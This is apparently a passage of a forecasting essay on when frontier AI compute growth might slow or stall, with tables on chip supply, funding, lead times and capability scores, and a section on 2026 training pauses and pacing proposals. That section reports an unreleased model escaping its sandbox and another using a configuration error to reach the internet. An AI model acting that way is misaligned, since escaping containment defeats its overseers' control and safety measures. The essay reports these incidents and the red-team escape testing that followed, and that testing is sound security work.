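| Loss of funding | Could cut chip purchases within months, by more than any other constraint, but looks unlikely soon | More likely if spending keeps outgrowing revenue |
| Chips and memory | Already limit growth | Ease only as new factories open |
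| Slow construction, labor and electrical equipment | Push up to a third of expected US capacity past its planned year | Mostly a matter of later dates |
| Texas grid approvals | Could idle finished sites in 2027 | Small, unless the pause lasts |
| State pauses on permits | About 3 to 10 GW, mainly in 2028 | Larger if pauses spread or last for years |
| Grid connections and power plants | Developers with early orders can mostly work around them | Probably the main physical limit on new sites |

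The total loss isn't simply the sum of the losses in the table. If there are too few chips to fill the buildings due in 2028, a delay to some of those buildings would reduce compute only slightly. Funding is the exception, because a collapse would cut both chip orders and new construction.

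## When the leading developers' compute growth must slow, and what a stall would take

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and they can do that only until they use most of what exists. At recent rates, they would reach that point around 2029 to 2031. Lead times and funding are also reasons to expect slower growth, in some cases before then. But slower growth in compute would not be enough to stall capabilities. If spending on chips stopped rising in 2027, the world's stock of compute would still roughly double that year. A stall would require a collapse in spending, or a cause that has little to do with the supply of chips.

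### A growing share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI had about 1.74 million. Chipmakers had sold 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The two companies therefore used between 18% and 24% of the compute in operation. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 15% to 20%. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI raises the share to between 38% and 51%. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and image or video models.

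OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they could add compute by outbidding other users as well as by waiting for new supply. Their demand probably contributed to a 30% rise in chip rental prices in the first months of 2026.

This kind of growth has a limit. Suppose that the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples. After *t* years their share is

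$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. These times are sensitive to both growth rates, and newer figures exist for each. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If compute grew as fast as spending, the two companies' combined compute grew about 3.4-fold a year. The world's capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year.

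| Growth of the two companies | Growth of the world's stock | Share doubles in | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 years | late 2030 |
| 4× a year | 2.6× a year | 1.6 years | early 2029 |
| 3.4× a year | 2.6× a year | 2.6 years | early 2031 |
| 3.4× a year | 3× a year | 5.5 years | 2037 |

Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because newer chips do more per dollar, but rental prices have risen. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above the prices it usually pays, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The limit would come sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also keep expanding, since five developers can't all take a larger share for long.

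Once the leading developers run out of other people's chips to rent, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep growing fourfold a year, spending on chips would then have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with chip performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold annually. Epoch AI suggests that spending could reach $1 trillion in 2027. It would then have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion in 2029, around 7% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

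OpenAI's plans already imply a milder slowdown. The company expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year previously.

### Longer waits for each tenfold increase

Edelman and Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI that uses figures from mid-2025, argue that growth slows because each larger investment takes longer to pay off. Nobody will spend a thousand times more on compute in one step when the returns are so uncertain. Investors prefer to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one. Meanwhile the time from planning a model to releasing it gets longer:

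| Compute investment | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

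Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, although elsewhere in the essay they treat eight months as their estimate and four as a plausible alternative. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. Growth at that rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect one around 2035 because the longer waits add up over successive rounds. That implies growth of only about 1.5-fold a year over the decade.

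So far, growth has sped up instead. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. One reason is that the developers started the next round before seeing the results of the last. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has now committed about $895 billion, almost all of it for compute, equipment leases and data centers. Another reason is that returns came quickly. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) finds that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold between January and August.

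The argument is stronger for chip factories, because extra money does less to shorten the wait. New factories have a lead time of four to five years, so if chipmakers decide to build them because of what AI companies earned in 2026, they will start producing around 2031. Until then, growth depends on factories that companies have already planned or can upgrade.

Lead times limit how fast a developer's whole fleet of chips can grow. Edelman and Ho expected that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of the fleet. That share can grow a lot where final runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. Developers have less to gain from moving chips from customers to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least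 two thirds of its compute budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Taking every chip away from its customers would increase the compute for those uses by at most half, and would end the revenue that pays for the chips.

### How much investors will pay

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues instead from the cost of the largest training systems. He compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the Stargate site in Abilene, due in 2026. Computing speed rises 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Cost rises 2.35-fold a year, reaching $22–28 billion for Abilene (Epoch AI's later estimate is $32 billion). At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought couldn't happen unless AI had become an enormous commercial success.

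When funding stops growing, compute can increase only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year by his estimate. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years, until about 2050. One commenter on the essay expected growth to slow somewhat less, to 1.56-fold a year, because chip factories would keep expanding. Another expected competition to reduce Nvidia's profit margin, which would make data centers 30% to 60% cheaper, though this could happen only once.

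Investors have since been more willing to lend than this argument suggests. Anthropic announced $50 billion of data center investment in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. $34.5 billion of that debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt Broadcom backs. The companies behind the deal call it the first in a program of more than 20 GW through 2028. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

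This arrangement mostly shifts the risk to Broadcom and Google, which would have to pay Anthropic's debts just as they were losing one of their largest chip customers. The big cloud companies also have less spare cash than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, their capital expenditure was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's revenue is the best available test of whether the borrowing makes sense. It rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from 2.5-fold to just under 1.5-fold. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation, in which case Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments. Its five largest contracts would cost an estimated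 $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

Saturation seems the less likely explanation. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, which is why it bought expensive short-term capacity. At the third quarter's growth rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss of $567 million, but that figure includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations.

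A spending ceiling five times higher would delay Nesov's limit by only about two years. If investors were willing to pay $700 billion for one training system instead of $140 billion, costs growing 2.35-fold a year would reach the new ceiling around 2030.

### Where the forecasts part

Epoch AI's outlook is more optimistic than any of these arguments. Its trends page, updated in November 2026, says growth in training compute, training costs and data center size appears set to continue through 2030. Epoch AI had also argued in a 2024 report that rapid scaling was technically feasible until then, but feasibility doesn't show that anyone will pay for it. If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, a single run in mid-2030 will cost around $260 billion.

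| Argument | When growth slows | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lead times (Edelman and Ho) | gradually, from 2025 | investment about 1.5× a year until 2035 |
| Funding (Nesov) | 2027 to 2029 | compute 1.4× a year |
| Share of world supply (Epoch AI) | within a few years, about 2029 to 2031 in most cases above | the world's rate, recently 2.6× to 3× a year |
| Trend continues (Epoch AI) | not before 2030 | no forecast |

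For the next two years, the forecasts differ less than the table suggests. Fivefold growth a year from Grok 4 gives a training run of about 6e28 FLOP in mid-2028, and Nesov expects about 5e28 FLOP from a 2028 training system. By mid-2030, continued fivefold growth would give 1.6e30 FLOP, 16 times the roughly 1e29 FLOP implied by Nesov's forecast of a slowdown. Most of the evidence about which forecast is right will therefore come from investment decisions in 2027 and 2028.

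A commenter on Nesov's essay predicted that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress in capabilities won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use large new systems and to exhaust what they can discover with the compute they have. The commenter also guessed, with low confidence, that freezing both compute and hiring would take two or three years to halve the rate of algorithmic progress.

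### What flat spending would do

A simple calculation shows why an end to spending growth is not enough for a stall. Set the world's compute at the end of 2025 to 1 and suppose that it tripled in 2026. It then ended the year at 3, so the year's spending bought 2 units. If spending stays the same in 2027 and chips improve by 1.49 times per dollar, the money buys 2.98 units:

$$\frac{3 + 2 \times 1.49}{3} \approx 2.0$$

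The table continues this to 2029. Its capability figures rest on the assumption that the ECI gains 14 points in a year when compute triples, and proportionally fewer when the logarithm of compute grows more slowly. This is the pessimistic version of the proportional rule, in which algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does.

| Year | Growth in the stock | ECI gain | ECI gain if returns halve |
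|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.0× | 14 points | |
| 2027 | 2.0× | 8.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 2028 | 1.7× | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 2029 | 1.6× | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |

With constant returns, growth eventually settles at about 5 points a year, because better chips alone keep the stock growing 1.49-fold a year. That is a severe slowdown, but it is still above the 3.5-point threshold for a stall. If chips stopped improving, so that a dollar bought no more compute each year than the year before, flat spending would lead to a stall in 2029.

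Spending still seems to be growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure will be $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic has about $70 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, compared with an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in compute spending in the third quarter.

### How far spending would have to fall

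For a stall in 2027, the logarithm of compute could grow at most a quarter as fast as in 2026. The stock could then increase by no more than

$$3^{1/4} \approx 1.32$$

That allows 0.95 units of new compute, while flat spending would buy 2.98, so capital expenditure would have to fall by 68%. The largest cloud companies would have to cut theirs from $770 billion to about $245 billion, well below what they spent in 2025.

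The calculation leaves out retired chips and delays, and it assumes that returns to compute stay constant. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Fall in spending needed for a stall in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 68% |
| The stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026 instead of tripling | 71% |
| Companies retire a tenth of all chips during 2027 | 58% |
| A dollar buys no more compute than in 2026 | 53% |
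| Returns to compute halve | 26% |
| Half of 2027's new chips are already paid for | no fall is large enough |
| Half of the progress from other sources continues regardless | no fall is large enough |

Chip retirements matter little for now because most chips are new. If the stock has tripled every year, chips more than three years old make up only about 4% of it. The delay between payment and use matters more. If half of the chips that come into use in 2027 were already paid for in late 2026, the stock grows 1.5-fold even with no further purchases. Models also come out months after their chips come into use, so a crash in early 2027 would hardly affect test scores before 2028.

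The last row uses the earlier estimate, based on Meta's Llama models, that compute accounts for 6.4 of the 14 points a year and everything else for 7.6. If half of those 7.6 points didn't depend on new chips, the ECI would still gain 3.8 points in a year when developers bought none. That is barely above the threshold, but buying no chips is the most extreme case possible.

A later crash in spending wouldn't need to be as deep to cause a stall, because older chips make up more of the total once growth has slowed. In the basic case, a 57% fall in 2028 would be enough after one year of flat spending, and a 50% fall in 2029 would be enough after two.

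The leading developers could soften a crash by renting, at lower prices, the capacity that others gave up. This would help less if one of them had caused the crash, and a fall of two thirds is hard to imagine unless OpenAI or Anthropic had trouble paying for the compute it has ordered.

### Falling returns with the chips in place

The halved returns in these tables match the earlier pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, where extra compute helped the larger models about half as much as the smaller ones. If returns also roughly halved at the frontier while spending stayed flat, the ECI would gain about 3.5 points in 2028, right at the threshold. If compute kept growing as fast as before, returns would have to fall by three quarters to bring the gain down to that threshold.

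Nesov gave two reasons why returns might fall, one of which is a shortage of text. Mixture-of-experts models need less compute but more data. A very sparse model trained with 5e28 FLOP would ideally use about 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 contained about 40 trillion. Developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit, but that would not make up the difference. They can also use less sparse models, video or synthetic data, so the shortage would probably reduce the returns to pre-training gradually. It would start to matter around 2028, at about the time funding might also stop growing.

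His other reason was that reasoning training might only make models more reliable at things they could already do. He cited a study that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models with reasoning training did better with only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Further training didn't move that point much. If this held in general, the original model would limit what reasoning training could achieve.

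The rise in ECI scores since then and AI agents' results in mathematics make a low limit less likely. But developers have probably also improved the underlying models, so these results don't rule out a low limit. Nesov expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

### Pauses and proposals to slow down

Developers could also stop improving their models while their data centers keep running. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed some training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according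 to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, then fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the repairs to weaknesses found in an earlier review.

Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow an incident. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training of the next flagship model would start in January instead of November. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research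 projects continue and should make up part of the lost time.

These pauses are too short to matter much for a yearly measure. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks without any progress would reduce the year's gain by 1.6 points, and 11 days would reduce it by 0.4. A stall would require the best score to stay flat for about nine months out of twelve. Other companies can also set new records while one pauses, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in the autumn. An extended delay would have a larger effect, but it would come late. Yahoo Finance, as quoted by UA.News, expects consequences for Anthropic in the second half of 2027 if the pause continues beyond January.

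In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12.

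Amodei's November essay turns this into proposals for US law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, covering risk assessment, audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable models. A longer Chinese version of the news report, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, explains how the last two would work. For 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a much stronger new model to help build its successors, and for the first 14 days it couldn't use any newly trained model for capability research. Regulators could extend the longer period considerably. The law could also limit the compute used to improve capabilities or, as Amodei prefers, forbid training beyond a set level of capability without adequate safeguards.

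The waiting periods would delay the feedback from AI to AI research without stopping it. If a developer produced a much stronger model every four months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of research for three quarters of that time, so most research would rely on the previous model. Amodei leaves the level of the capability limit to regulators. The limit could cause a stall only if they set it close to what models can already do and it covered every developer near the frontier, including those outside the United States.

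OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show they can control AI at each level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, another form of the loss used in scaling laws. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI didn't say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

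None of these proposals is law, and authorities could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. President Trump has been skeptical of calls for a slowdown, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, so it has more money for compute than it had before it called for restraint.

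A stall caused by a legal limit could also end quickly. Developers would keep receiving chips they had already ordered and could use them to serve customers or run permitted research. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a developer that resumed training after twelve months could have more than twice as much for its next model as when it stopped.
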